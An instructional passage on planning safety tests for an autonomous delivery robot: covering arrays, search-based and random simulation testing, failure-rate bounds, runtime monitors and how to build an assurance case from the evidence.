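The team tests the decision program first because each test takes about a second and faults in the program would spoil later tests. The program has few states, so the team can follow the Bristol order and finish within a day.

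For perception, the team lists eight conditions with four levels each, such as light, weather, the state of the lens and the type of person ahead. By the formula for covering arrays, 520 rows are always enough to include every three-way combination. One image per row would be too few to test a neural network, so the team draws exact positions, sizes and angles ten times for each row, making 5,200 simulations. Every three-way combination appears in at least ten simulations and in about 81 on average. If the network misses a person in 10% of the images with some combination, ten simulations of it have a 65% chance of including at least one miss.

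Search suits the planner because near misses are common and give a graded score. The team runs 100,000 tests in the simplified simulator and reruns 2,000 of them in the full one. Most of the 2,000 are the worst cases, but a few hundred are tests the planner appeared to pass easily, included to check the simplified simulator. The stopping rule is only a practical choice, since a search cannot show that no failures remain.

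Some coverage holes will need people who respond to the robot, such as a pedestrian who steps aside and then back. The team starts with a simple rule that makes the pedestrian move when the robot comes within a set distance. This kind of rule performed nearly as well as Q-learning on the Bristol road with five pedestrians. If cells remain empty, the team has time for 3,000 training runs and 1,200 tests with a learned agent. Otherwise, it saves the 350 hours these would take.

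The random trips come last and use the repaired software. If 12,000 trips pass without a serious failure, the failure rate in the simulator is probably below one in 4,000. If a serious failure occurs, the software must be repaired and the count restarted. The plan leaves 1,122 hours, about a third of the budget, for reruns of flaky failures and for tests after repairs. This is enough for one full repeat of the random trips, with almost no time left for anything else.

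Even after a perfect result, the rate of serious failures could still be one in 4,000 trips. A fleet of 100 robots that each make 20 trips a day completes 2,000 trips daily, so it could have a serious failure every two days. To show a rate below one in a million, the team would need about three million trips without a failure, which would take its ten computers nearly three years. The team therefore also needs protection against faults the tests miss, such as an independent monitor that stops the robot whenever anything comes too close. The Department of Defense calls this runtime assurance and accepts weaker test evidence for the rest of the system if the team has validated the monitor.

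The team also takes the physical robot to a closed yard for 200 runs. Half repeat simulated near misses and half repeat ordinary trips. If the real robot takes noticeably longer to stop than the simulated one, the team corrects the simulator and repeats the affected tests.

### Putting the results into an assurance case

The plan produces counts of combinations, lists of failures, a statistical bound and measurements from a yard. An assurance case combines these into an argument. As the Department of Defense describes it, the team states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. The team also records reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and answers them.

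For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it does not injure people when it crosses a side street. One smaller claim is that the robot detects people in all the listed conditions, which the covering array supports. Another is that it makes the right decision once it has detected someone, which the decision tests and the search support. A third is that the simulator predicts real stopping distances, which the yard tests support. A defeater for the first claim would be that nobody listed low sun as a condition. The team would then have to test in low sun or forbid trips when the sun is low.

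Combining the coverage figures into one score would give a meaningless result. Suppose that the tests covered all 60 pairs of state changes, all 3,584 combinations of conditions and 150 of the 200 situations. The three percentages are 100%, 100% and 75%, and their average is 92%. Pooling the items instead gives 3,794 out of 3,844, or 99%. Neither figure shows that 50 situations are untested. If the team divided the weather into more levels and covered the new combinations too, the pooled figure would rise further, even though those 50 situations would still be untested. One simulation can also count towards several lists, so adding the counts would include the same evidence more than once.

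A coverage percentage measures how much of a list the tests have covered, not the probability that the system is safe. A situation score of 75% does not mean that the robot is safe in 75% of encounters, because the empty cells may be very common or very rare on real streets. In the assurance case, each score supports only the claim about its own list, and the team has to explain each remaining gap separately.

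Failure rates can be combined if they refer to the same kind of encounter. Suppose the robot fails to detect a person in at most one of 1,000 encounters, and makes a dangerous decision in at most one of 2,000 encounters in which it does detect the person. One of these errors then occurs in at most 1.5 of 1,000 encounters. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The team cannot estimate these rates directly from the covering array, because rare conditions appear in it far more often than on the street. It would have to reweight the array's results or use the random trips instead.

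Much of an assurance case depends on judgement. According to the Department of Defense, the method's drawbacks include the difficulty of assessing overall confidence and the time needed to write and maintain the case. A software update adds to this work because the team has to decide which evidence still applies. A new route planner may leave the perception results valid, but a new camera would affect nearly every claim.
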